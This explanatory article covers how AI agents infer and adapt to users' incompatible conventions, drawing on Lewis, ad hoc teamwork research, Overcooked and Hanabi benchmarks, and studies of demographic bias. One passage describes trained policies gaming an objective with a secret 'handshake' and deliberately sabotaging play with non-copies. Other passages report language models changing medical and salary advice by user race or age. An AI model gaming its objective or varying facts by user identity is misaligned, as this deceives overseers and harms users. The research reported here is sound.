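# How one AI agent should serve people who follow incompatible conventions

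## What is a convention, and when do users' conventions conflict?

A convention is one of several workable solutions to a recurring coordination problem, and it stays in place because each party expects the others to follow it. Examples include driving on the right, the words of a language, and the order in which people write the parts of a date. Most conventions develop within a group whose members deal with one another, and they cause little trouble there. But an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on people's behalf) works with members of many groups at once. An American reads "03/04" as 4 March and a British reader reads it as 3 April, so neither order will suit both when the same agent writes to them.

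### The coordination game

The standard account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). A philosophical note, *Convention for One* (2026), still calls it arguably the received view. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and there is more than one way to do it. For example, two friends want to meet and hardly care where, or two rowers must keep the same stroke. In Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes, and the callers could reconnect only if one of them rang again while the other waited. Residents soon settled on the rule that the original caller rings back. A rule that the called party rings back, or the older of the two, would have worked almost as well.

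The smallest version of such a problem has two parties with two options each. For example, the assistant writes a date with either the month or the day first, and the user reads the first number as one or the other. Both gain 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

| | User reads month first | User reads day first |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant writes month first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Assistant writes day first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

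Two of the four cells are equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing alone, and the two are equally good. Lewis defines a slightly stricter condition, a coordination equilibrium, in which nobody would have been better off if any one other person had acted differently either. For example, the user who reads the month first wants to keep doing so and also wants the assistant to keep writing it first.

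Each side's best choice depends on how confident it is about what the other will do. Suppose a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0. If the assistant gives probability p to the user reading the month first, then writing the month first scores p on average and writing the day first scores 1 − p, so the month should come first whenever p is above 0.5. Lewis gives this threshold and then shows how far different payoffs can move it. Suppose instead that matching on the first option scores 3 and matching on the second scores 1. Choosing the first when the other party chooses the second loses 26, and the opposite mismatch scores 0. The first option now scores 3p − 26(1 − p) on average and the second scores 1 − p, so the first is better only if p exceeds 0.9. Two people can therefore both know that the first convention is better and still keep to the second, because neither is sure enough that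 the other person will switch.

Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) quotes his later version, which changes "everyone" to "almost everyone" and adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on. The later version also makes conventions arbitrary by requiring a possible alternative, a second regularity incompatible with the first, to which people would want one another to conform if almost everyone already did.

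Once a convention exists, precedent keeps it going. Because people have conformed in the past, they expect each other to keep conforming. That expectation gives each of them a reason to conform, which in turn adds to the precedents. The law can help sustain a convention but isn't necessary. Lewis remarks that drivers who expected everyone else to drive on the left would do so too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

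The article *Convention* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys objections to nearly every clause of the definition. One of them, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, bears directly on AI assistants. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. Many people who write the month first in dates have presumably never thought of it as a choice, and they will not think to mention it to an assistant.

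People also disagree about how large a group must be to have a convention. *Convention for One* argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. For example, a forgetful man writes "CER" for cereal in his shopping lists, and a woman who wakes at night tips over her pill bottle so that she will know in the morning that she has taken the pill. Such cases matter for an assistant whether or not philosophers would call them conventions. If the man asks an assistant to buy what is on his list, knowing his country or employer will not help it much in reading the list.

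### What is not a convention

As a rough test, a choice is a matter of convention if the right act depends on what the partner (the person or program the agent must coordinate with) expects. Much of what users want from an agent has nothing to do with convention.

A preference is not a convention, because it doesn't depend on what other people do. Someone who finds long answers tiresome wants short ones even if everyone else likes long ones. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) gives the example of a very religious person for whom a skullcap represents a compact with God. That person is not following a convention, because they would wear the cap even if nobody else did, though someone else might wear the same cap to follow a dress code. Moral norms are not conventions either, since people hold to them unconditionally. Other people's cruelty, for example, does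 not excuse one's own. Facts also don't depend on what users expect. Users may have different conventions for writing the date 4 March, but these don't change whether an invoice is due that day.

The demands of a task are like facts in this respect. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each pull one of four levers and score only if both pull the same good one. In one context only one lever is good, so any competent partner will pull it. In another, two levers are good, and the choice depends on what the pair has settled on. So when many competent partners all do the same thing, the task probably requires it, and when they differ, they are probably following different conventions.

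The test doesn't cleanly separate conventions from social norms, because Bicchieri holds that people follow social norms conditionally too. In her view, a person can reasonably justify not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays. Conventions and social norms differ in what people stand to gain by following them. Someone who wants to coordinate, and expects others to follow a convention, has every reason to follow it too. But a social norm often requires something a person would rather not do, so it depends on praise or punishment.

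A practice can be both a convention and a norm. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people reproach those who break them. Southwood and Eriksson deny that either entails the other. They argue that a norm exists where people accept that one *must* act in a certain way, while a convention only requires that people act that way, expect others to, and want to match them. A user who gets a date in an unfamiliar order may misread it, or may read it correctly but think the order is wrong. Scoring a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0 accounts for the misreading but not the disapproval.

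### Self-play and cross-play

Machine-learning researchers ran into the same problem when they trained agents to cooperate. They call the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, given what it has seen so far, a policy. In self-play they train a policy with a copy of itself as the partner and score it the same way. In cross-play they score it with a separately trained agent. Since the two players may have different roles, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, average over both ways of seating them:

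XP(π₁, π₂) = ½ [J(π₁, π₂) + J(π₂, π₁)]

Here J is the expected score of a pair, and the policy named first takes the first seat.

A policy's score with a copy of itself and its score with a different policy can differ as much as the game allows. In an example that Muglich and colleagues take from chess, two players greet each other with a handshake or a fist bump and receive +1 if the greetings match and −1 if they do not. A policy that always shakes hands scores +1 with a copy of itself, as does one that always bumps fists, but the two score −1 together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn in self-play to swerve left or right to avoid a collision. Each training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

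*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in a game where two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play scored the full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Because the nine 1-point levers are equally good, each training run settled on one of them by chance. A perfect self-play score therefore doesn't show whether an agent can coordinate with agents from other runs.

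Researchers can test which policies are compatible by pairing each one with every other and putting the scores in a table. For example, a table could compare four policies for writing dates over ten exchanges. In each exchange, both parties write a date before seeing the other's. Two of the policies never change their date order. The other two copy the order their partner last used, but in the first exchange one puts the month first and the other puts the day first. Each cell gives the average score per exchange.

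| | Always month first | Always day first | Copier, opens month first | Copier, opens day first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always month first** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Always day first** | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Copier, opens month first** | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Copier, opens day first** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rigid policies fail with each other, and a copier fails with either of them in the first exchange at most. But the two copiers never match, because each switches to the order the other has just dropped, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side.

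*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), a paper on training agents that can lead as well as follow, builds on such tables to define a system of conventions as a collection of sets of policies, C₁ to C_q, that together cover every policy possible in the task. Policies in the same set score well together. The sets may overlap, because an adaptive policy can belong to several. For example, if one set holds English speakers and another holds French speakers, a bilingual speaker is in both. A useful system should let an observer predict whether two policies are compatible just from the sets they belong to.

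The copiers show how this division into sets can fail. Each copier works with both rigid policies and so could belong to either set, yet two copiers paired together score nothing. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility may be non-transitive in some tasks (one policy works with a second and the second with a third, but the first does not work with the third), and they check whether their own trained policies separate cleanly.

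They find the sets by grouping policies whose rows in the table look alike. Their other method approximates each score X_ij as the sum, over all conventions s, of Z_is · w_s · Z_js. Z_is runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far policy i belongs to convention s, and w_s is the value of that convention to two policies that share it. If the month-first convention has value 1, two writers who fully belong to it score 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while a month-first writer and a day-first writer share no convention and score 0. The formula assumes that any two followers of a convention are compatible, which is false when they must do different things and have no way to tell who does which. Oberlin's callers avoided this problem because both knew who had placed the call.

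This definition leaves out expectations, which are central for Lewis, so a set of policies that work together counts as a convention even if nobody has ever used it. The score table therefore lists the solutions available in a task, but an agent still has to learn which of them a particular user expects.

### The date example and three situations

Suppose an assistant must write "03/04" for a population in which 70% of users read the month first (convention A) and 30% read the day first (convention B). A match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0. Both readings give a real date, so a misreading can't be detected from the text alone. An assistant that knows only these shares can be 0.7 confident that a user follows A. That is above the threshold of 0.5, but if a mismatch were as bad as in the lopsided game above, the threshold would be 0.9 and 0.7 would fall well short.

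Whether and how two users' conventions conflict depends on how the users are related. Often the users never interact. Each gets a private reply, so writing a date month first for one doesn't affect the other. The assistant's only difficulty is using the right order for each person.

Users' conventions conflict when the users share one outcome, such as a document, a road or a codebase. If one reader puts the day first and another puts the month first, one of them will misread "03/04" in the same contract, whichever order the assistant intended. On a road, mixing conventions is itself dangerous, because drivers who keep left will collide with drivers who keep right.

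Some conventions may also be better than others. Lewis requires only that a convention be good enough for everyone to do his part if the others do. In one of his examples, two people can meet at any of three places, worth 1.5, 1.2 and 1 to both of them, and all three meetings are equilibria. Hunters who always go off separately to catch rabbits also follow a convention, even though they would eat better if they hunted stag together. In the date example, a match on B might be worth 1.5 and a match on A only 1. Users can also disagree about which convention is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants, so each meeting place is worth 2 to one of them and 1 to the other. Conventions can differ in quality whether the users share a document or never meet.

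An agent whose users follow incompatible conventions has three options. It can adapt to each user by following the convention they already use. It can set one standard and hold everyone to it. Or it can negotiate an agreement with each user, either in words or by acting on a convention the user does not yet follow and seeing whether they adopt it.

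## How can an agent tell which convention a new user follows?

Few users will say which convention they follow, so an agent that adapts to them has to infer it from what they write and do.

### From a cue to a choice

Research on ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation with partners the agent has neither met nor trained with, often treats this problem as identifying the partner's type. A type is a description of how a partner behaves, such as "writes the month first". The agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each type before observing the partner. After an observation, it multiplies each type's prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that a partner of that type would do what the agent observed. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the updated probabilities add up to 1. The agent chooses the action that scores best on average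 under these probabilities, and uses them as the prior for the next observation.

In the date example, 70% of users put the month first (A) and 30% put the day first (B). Suppose the assistant notices a cue, such as the user's spelling, that points to the right convention 90% of the time in both groups. Then:

P(A | cue for A) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 0.955

P(B | cue for B) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.794

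Both beliefs are above 0.5, so the assistant should follow the cue. It will then be right 90% of the time, against 70% if it writes the month first for everyone. But its guesses of B are wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 22 for A, because A users are so common that their misleading cues make up that share of all the cues for B. Whether the assistant should ask the user when it has that much doubt depends on how disruptive the question would be.

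With these numbers, 10% of the users in each group give a misleading cue, so both groups still get the wrong order at the same rate. A weaker cue puts the rarer group, B, at a disadvantage. If the cue is right only 65% of the time, the belief in B after a cue for B is about 0.44, so the assistant should write the month first for everyone. Every B user then gets the wrong order and no A user does. The same thing happens with the better cue if wrongly writing the day first does so much harm that the threshold for B rises to 0.9.

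A second cue for B would raise the belief to about 0.97, but only if the two cues are independent. A London phone number and a mention of a British shop are not independent. A Londoner may well give both, even one who writes dates the American way because their employer does. An assistant that counts them as separate evidence will be more confident than it should be.

The best evidence is the user's own use of the convention. Someone who writes "25/03" puts the day first, since there is no 25th month, but "03/04" could be in either order. In an ordinary year, 221 of the 365 dates have a day above 12, so a random date written in figures shows the user's order about 61% of the time.

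This method also needs a complete list of types. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska et al., 2026) points out that type-based methods assume the designers know the possible types and can supply a policy for each. An assistant that knows only A and B can't classify a user who writes "2026-03-04", because neither type would write a date that way.

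### From one user to the next

The prior has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is the agent's earlier users. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, built a model of how people do this with words, which they call CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference). It has two levels. The lower one holds a belief about what words mean to one particular partner k, written φ_k. The upper one, Θ, holds a belief about the whole community, including how much its members vary. After the observations D_k from that partner, the agent updates both levels together:

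P(φ_k, Θ | D_k) ∝ P(D_k | φ_k) · P(φ_k | Θ) · P(Θ)

The first term is how well a usage explains what the partner has just said or done. The middle term is how likely a member of a given community is to use words that way, and the last is what the agent believed about the partner's community beforehand. For example, a doctor expects most people to understand "dog" but fewer to understand "sclerotic aorta", and thinks a new colleague is more likely to understand it than a new patient.

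A speaker in the model chooses words that should work on average across the meanings the listener may have in mind, and weighs this against the effort of a longer message. This explains why descriptions commonly get shorter in experiments where one person repeatedly describes odd shapes to another. A speaker may begin with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and end a few rounds later with "martini". The long description guards against misunderstanding, and the speaker can drop it once the listener's choices show that the short one works.

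Hawkins and colleagues compare three answers to how much one partner's habits should affect what the agent expects of the next. With no pooling, the agent learns about each partner separately and starts afresh with every new one. With complete pooling, it keeps one set of beliefs for all partners and updates it after every interaction. CHAI uses partial pooling, in which the agent learns about each partner separately but also uses what it learns to adjust its expectations of the next.

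The date example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the assistant's past experience amounts to ten observations, seven of A and three of B. It then starts work at a new company, where each user it meets writes ten dates, all with the day first. Complete pooling counts every date as a new observation, while partial pooling counts each user once, because ten dates from one person are mostly evidence about that person. The table gives the probability that the next user will put the day first.

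| | After one day-first user | After five day-first users |
|---|---|---|
| **No pooling** | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Partial pooling** | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| **Complete pooling** | 0.65 | 0.88 |

With complete pooling, one user is enough to change the order the assistant uses with strangers. With partial pooling it takes five, and without pooling it never happens. If the sixth user puts the month first after all, an assistant with partial pooling can switch as soon as that user writes one clear date. An assistant with complete pooling would need 47 such dates before its belief in B fell below one half. (CHAI gives older observations less weight, which would shorten the wait.)

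A complete-pooling model predicts that a speaker describing shapes will keep using the short description when the partner changes. A no-pooling model predicts that the speaker will return to the full description every time. A partial-pooling model predicts that the speaker will use a longer description after each change, but that the first description each new partner hears will be shorter than the one the previous partner first heard.

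To test this, Hawkins and colleagues recruited 92 people online and put them in 23 networks of four. Each person played sixteen trials with each of the other three in turn. In a trial, the speaker typed a description of one of four abstract figures, the listener tried to pick it out, and both saw the result. Partners swapped roles regularly, and a coloured avatar identified each player's current partner.

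The results fit partial pooling. On a logarithmic scale, descriptions shortened by 0.19 each round with the same partner and lengthened by 0.43 when the partner changed. Opening descriptions also shortened by 0.2 from one partner to the next. People who weren't partners at the time came to use more of the same words, although nobody had told them to agree. In simulations of complete pooling, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after the first change of partner because the simulated people kept using what had worked before, but there was no such fall in the experiment.

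The experiment differs from an assistant's situation in two ways. The figures had no established names, so the players were creating conventions, whereas people who write dates already have one. The players also stayed within a circle of four, so what they learned from one partner was likely to hold for the next, while an assistant's next user may come from a different group. Hawkins and colleagues note that the model can take extra levels for sub-communities. With a level for each company, an assistant that had met five day-first users at one firm could infer a lot about the sixth user there but little about users elsewhere.

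### What stays the same when the partner changes

Some of what an agent learns should carry over to the next partner in full, because the rules of the task don't depend on who the partner is. Shih and colleagues, whose lever game illustrated the difference between conventions and the demands of a task, built this into the agent's policy. They split the neural network into one part for the task, which serves every partner, and a separate part for each partner i. The probability that the agent takes action a in situation s is the product of the two:

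π_i(a | s) = g_task(a | s) · g_i(a | z) / Z_i

Here z is the summary of the situation that the task part passes on, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the formula alone, either part could learn both kinds of knowledge. To keep them separate, training adds a penalty for any gap between the task part's output and the average of the agent's policies across all its training partners. The task part then learns to choose the action that every partner calls for or, when partners differ, to spread its probability over the actions that work with some of them.

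Suppose there are four levers, of which 2 and 4 are good, and the training partners are evenly divided between those two. The task part then gives the levers probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps this part and starts a new partner part with no preference, so it tries only levers 2 and 4. If the partner part soon settles on 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the products are 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, and the agent pulls lever 2 with probability 0.75. An agent that had to learn everything again would waste some of its first pulls on levers 1 and 3.

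Shih and colleagues tested this on the lever game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Agents with the penalty generally adapted to new partners better than agents with one network for all partners or agents with separate parts but no penalty.

The partner part is also worth keeping when the same partner moves to a new task, if people carry their conventions over. In a study of 23 pairs of people, the pairs did so. They practised on one set of lever problems and then got another. On their first try at the new set, they coordinated much better on problems where the two good levers were the same as before than on problems with a new choice.

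The model treats a partner's choices in different situations as independent, so an agent using it ignores useful evidence when conventions tend to occur together. For example, a user who writes the month first is more likely to want temperatures in Fahrenheit.

A partner may also behave unexpectedly because they can't do anything else. Someone who leaves a heavy box for a household robot may be following a division of labour, or may be unable to lift it. Tisnikar and colleagues try to estimate what a partner can do and reuse the estimate in later tasks. Their agent guesses many lists of abilities and predicts how the two partners would have done the last task under each. It keeps the lists that led to predictions resembling what happened, and assumes the partner has the abilities that appear in most of them.

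In a simulated household with 20 abilities, this recovered the partner's list almost perfectly within five tasks, and the simulated human corrected the robot much less often. In a cooking game with ten abilities, the estimates also improved, and the agent assigned fewer impossible actions to its partner. But for two of the three kinds of partner, the share of the agent's actions they corrected hardly changed. There were many equally good ways to cook the dish, and even when the agent knew which ones the partner could manage, it didn't know which one they would choose.

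Recordings of real people were harder to interpret. Fifteen people played 225 rounds of the cooking game with some of their abilities switched off. When the agent compared each round with a single predicted course of play, it got between 46% and 75% of the abilities wrong, depending on which were missing. Comparing each round with up to 50 different courses of play cut the error rate to between 27% and 39%, which is still high. Telling inability from preference matters for assistants too, since a user who never opens a spreadsheet may prefer plain text or may not have the software.

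### When identity stands in for the convention

A user's first message often contains no date or measurement, but it may well contain a name, a place or a dialect. An agent can use these cues to infer the user's group, and then infer their conventions from the group. Each inference adds error. Suppose there are two nationalities that usually write dates in different orders. If the agent identifies the right nationality 90% of the time, and 90% of each nationality use their usual order, the agent will predict a user's date order correctly only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

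Such cues still help when the right answer depends on the user's group. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (2024) collected questions that have different answers for Americans and Britons, such as what colour a football is, and added cues such as the spelling "color" or "colour". An assistant that ignores the spelling can only guess. Models can also use information about the user's group to choose a convention. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found that ChatGPT was more likely to choose "apartment" over "flat" when the user claimed to speak American English than when they claimed to speak British English.

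The test closest to the date example concerns units of measurement. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations for users from ten countries, with cues such as a phone number or the name of a local shop. They then asked models for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price shown in a picture. With one cue, the best models of each family named the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. But they still often answered in the wrong units. They did much better when prompted to work out the user's background before answering, though a gap remained in the smaller models.

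A model that ignores cues about the user still follows someone's convention. Without any cue, the models mostly gave metric units, which don't suit Americans, and prices in dollars, which suit hardly anyone else.

A user's country is only a rough guide. In the same study, Miao and colleagues had to leave Britain out of the questions on distance and room size because people there use both metric and imperial units. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which studied values rather than units, found that even telling GPT models which culture to answer for failed to improve the fit, or made it worse, for 19–29% of countries and territories.

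The more serious danger is that the cue changes answers that have nothing to do with convention. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added questions whose answers should be the same for everyone to real conversations between people and chatbots. For example, a doctor had checked that the advice on each medical symptom should not depend on who was asking. On just under half of the medical questions, Llama 3's probability of answering yes showed a statistically detectable difference between Black and White users, though the difference may be small on any one question. Both models tested were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and both suggested lower starting salaries for most non-White users. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400.

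Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* that the direction of such gaps can depend on how the user's race is signalled. They put 14.8 million requests for advice to three models, including GPT-5.2, and signalled race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. The resulting changes in the answers had an average correlation of about 0.66 between different signals for the same race, compared with about 0.98 between Black and White users when the kind of signal was the same. A test with only one kind of signal gave a different result from the majority about which race came out ahead in 32.4% of cases. Kearney and colleagues used only earlier conversations, so their finding that answers shift is more secure than their findings about who gains.

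Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model does not identify the user's group. GPT-5.2 identified a Black user 99.3% of the time from an explicit label but only 9.7% of the time from dialect. OLMo 2, one of the smaller models, never identified a Black user from dialect, yet its answers differed more with dialect than those of the other two. Stopping a model from guessing a user's race would therefore not be enough to stop dialect from affecting its advice.

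A workable limit is that an assistant may use cues about a user's identity to choose a convention, such as the order of day and month in a date, but not to decide a fact, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. Developers can check whether an assistant stays within this limit by changing the cue and keeping the rest of the request the same, as Kearney et al. and Tonneau et al. did.

Once a user has shown which convention they follow, an agent should give little weight to cues about their identity. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that a British user puts the day first, and the user then writes "12/25". If someone who puts the month first is 100 times as likely to write that as someone who puts the day first, the probability that this user puts the month first rises from 10% to about 92%.

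Language models don't reliably give direct evidence this much weight. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users who stated their gender, age, race or social status and then talked about hobbies, food or traits that stereotypes link to a different group. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity showed which group each model associated with the user. For Llama 3.1, the classifier indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, even though users had stated theirs. Users could hardly have found this out by asking, because the models rarely named the stereotyped group in their answers.

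Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the error by adjusting the models' internal activity towards the group the user had stated. For users who had not stated a group, adjusting it towards "no information" mostly failed, and in some cases the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before.

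## How well do agents adapt to people they have never worked with?

An agent must work out which convention a user follows and then act on it in time to help. Researchers test both abilities together by pairing an agent with a stranger and scoring what the pair achieves.

### Early tests

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could cooperate with teammates it had never met. Their example was a group of strangers who run to help an injured cyclist in a foreign park. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and the strangers don't all share a language.

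They also proposed a way to compare two agents. The tester draws a task and a competent team at random from a pool, removes one member, and has each agent in turn take that member's place. After many draws, the agent with the higher total score is the better teammate for that pool.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a game based on Overcooked to test how well agents work with human partners. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. Some kitchens need a convention. In one, the cooks walk round a ring and bump into each other unless they both go clockwise or both anticlockwise.

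Carroll and colleagues trained some agents only with other AI agents, and another with a network that had learned from recorded games to predict what people do next. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with that network scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

The agents trained only with other agents had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In the ring, they expected everyone to go the same way at a given stage of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. A partner's unexpected mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game such as Go helps the agent.

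These agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated person, probably because real people adapted to them. For example, some agents always carried soup away by the same route, even if someone was standing there, and people learned to stay out of the way. So a decent score may mean that the person did most of the adapting. The agents often fail when people do something unusual. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a paper on the limits of this test, reports that they stall even in the simplest kitchen if a person leaves plates on several counters. Some stand in a corner, and others keep picking up an onion and putting it down again.

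### Training with a varied set of partners

The standard remedy has two stages and needs no recordings of people. Developers first train a varied set of partners. They then freeze those partners, so that they stop learning, and train a new agent to get the highest average score with them. The result is a best response to the population:

π* = the policy π that maximises Σ_k w_k · J(π, π_k)

Here π_k is one of the partners, w_k is its share of the population, and J is again the expected score of a pair.

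In the date example, an agent that always writes the month first averages 0.7. An agent that starts with the month first and then copies the user averages 0.97 over ten exchanges, because it loses only the first exchange with each day-first user. Training for the average score therefore rewards adaptation even if no one programs it in, as long as the training partners include both kinds of user.

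Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used this approach in a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 partners by self-play, changing only the random numbers each network started from. Because the runs were independent, the partners could settle on different conventions. They also kept three versions of each partner (untrained, half as good as when fully trained, and fully trained) so that the final agent would play with partners of different skill.

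In simulation, an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play delivered 10.6 soups per game with a model of a human player. When its training partners included only fully trained versions, that score fell to 4.7, and its score with an untrained partner fell from 8.6 to 1.0. Much of the benefit therefore came from practice with partners who played badly, not only from a variety of conventions. In a study where 114 people each played with agents from every method, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with an imitation of people, and participants preferred them as partners.

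Fictitious Co-Play leaves the choice of conventions to chance, so several partners may settle on the same one. Developers could instead reward partners for acting differently from one another, but partners can act differently and still follow the same convention, as Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. For example, two pairs of cooks may divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. If the pairs swapped partners, they would score just as well as before.

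Their own method, CoMeDi, rewards incompatibility. It trains conventions one after another, and each new policy π_n tries to maximise:

J(π_n, π_n) − α · J(π_n, π*) + β · J_M(π_n, π*)

The first term is the policy's score with a copy of itself. The second subtracts its score with π*, here the earlier convention most compatible with it. Suppose the first convention is to write the month first, and α is 1. A new policy that also writes the month first, but with dots instead of slashes, scores 1 with itself and 1 with the earlier policy, totalling 0. A policy that writes the day first scores 1 with itself and 0 with the earlier one, totalling 1, so training favours it.

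With only these two terms, a policy could appear to follow a new convention when it doesn't. It could write the month first but open with a secret greeting, then write nonsense if the partner didn't return it. It would score 1 with itself and 0 with the earlier policy. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In Overcooked, a cook might put a plate in an odd place and stop cooperating if the partner left it there.

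The third term, J_M, closes the loophole with mixed play. Up to a random moment in each game, the players' moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. After that, each policy plays with a copy of itself and tries to score as much as it can. A policy that writes nonsense when a greeting is missing now loses points, because it can't tell whether its partner is a stranger or a copy.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a small game in which two players on a line try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. Without mixed play, a player deliberately stepped off the line in 16% of games with the earlier convention. With a moderate weight on mixed play, this never happened, and the new policy also got a perfect score with a copy of itself. Too much weight made the new convention more like the old one, and the two policies coordinated perfectly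 in 24% of games.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained a single agent on the conventions that CoMeDi had found in the ring-shaped kitchen, and 25 people played with it. People paired with this agent averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 when the conventions came from training without mixed play, 2.24 when training rewarded different actions, and 2.08 for plain self-play. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25.

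It's less clear that the variety of conventions explains this result. Sarkar and colleagues used a classifier to match moments in the games to eight learned conventions. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had found, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. But nobody kept to one convention throughout, so an agent that could follow only the most common one would often have failed to coordinate.

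### New kitchens, and partners who adapt

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, and that almost all of them test agents in the kitchens where they trained. Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained six partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, kept early and middle versions of each as in Fictitious Co-Play, and trained a final agent with all of them. The final agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which required it to anticipate its partner's moves.

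Seventy-three people played in two kitchens with this agent and with five others, including agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. The new agent scored highest, although it had not trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. The players also rated it the most adaptable.

Zhang and colleagues' training partners averaged 0.30 on a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, compared with 0.43 for CoMeDi's. The measure also counts differences that don't affect compatibility, a weakness Sarkar and colleagues identified. Still, the result suggests that practice in many kitchens can make up for less variety among partners.

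Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal summary of the game mostly captured a partner's general skill rather than their particular intentions. For example, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but finished filling the other pot when its partner was weak, so that at least one soup would cook. Knowing a partner's skill helps with beginners, but an agent also needs to know which way round the ring a skilled partner will go.

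All these methods train with partners that have stopped learning, but real people keep adapting. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work with partners who adapt to it. They started with a few agents that each followed a fixed plan, trained simulated humans to adapt to them, and then trained the final agent with those simulated humans. Because only one side learned at a time, the two could not develop a convention that only they shared.

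The robot played a version of Overcooked that neither player can complete alone, with eight adaptive partners it had not met. It succeeded in 90% of games, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. The simulated humans had learned to wait until their partner's plan became clear, and the robot had learned to commit to a recipe first. The other agents kept switching recipes along with their partners, much like the two copiers in the date example. All the partners were simulated, however, and a person who expects the robot to follow may not wait for it to choose.

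### Fitting in with an established community

In Overcooked, a player can see most of what a partner is doing. Conventions matter more in the card game Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own and must rely on a limited number of hints. Agents trained together can give a hint a private meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to show that the newest card was playable, a meaning no person would guess.

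The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can play with people who share a set of conventions. Its designers collected over 147,000 games from an online community whose members follow the H-Group conventions. They trained networks as stand-ins for people, first by imitating the players and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitation. Entrants may study 3,079 of the recorded games, and their agent then plays 1,000 games with the stand-ins.

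A perfect score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. The table shows the average scores of some of the agents, with medians in brackets.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.0 (22) | not tested |
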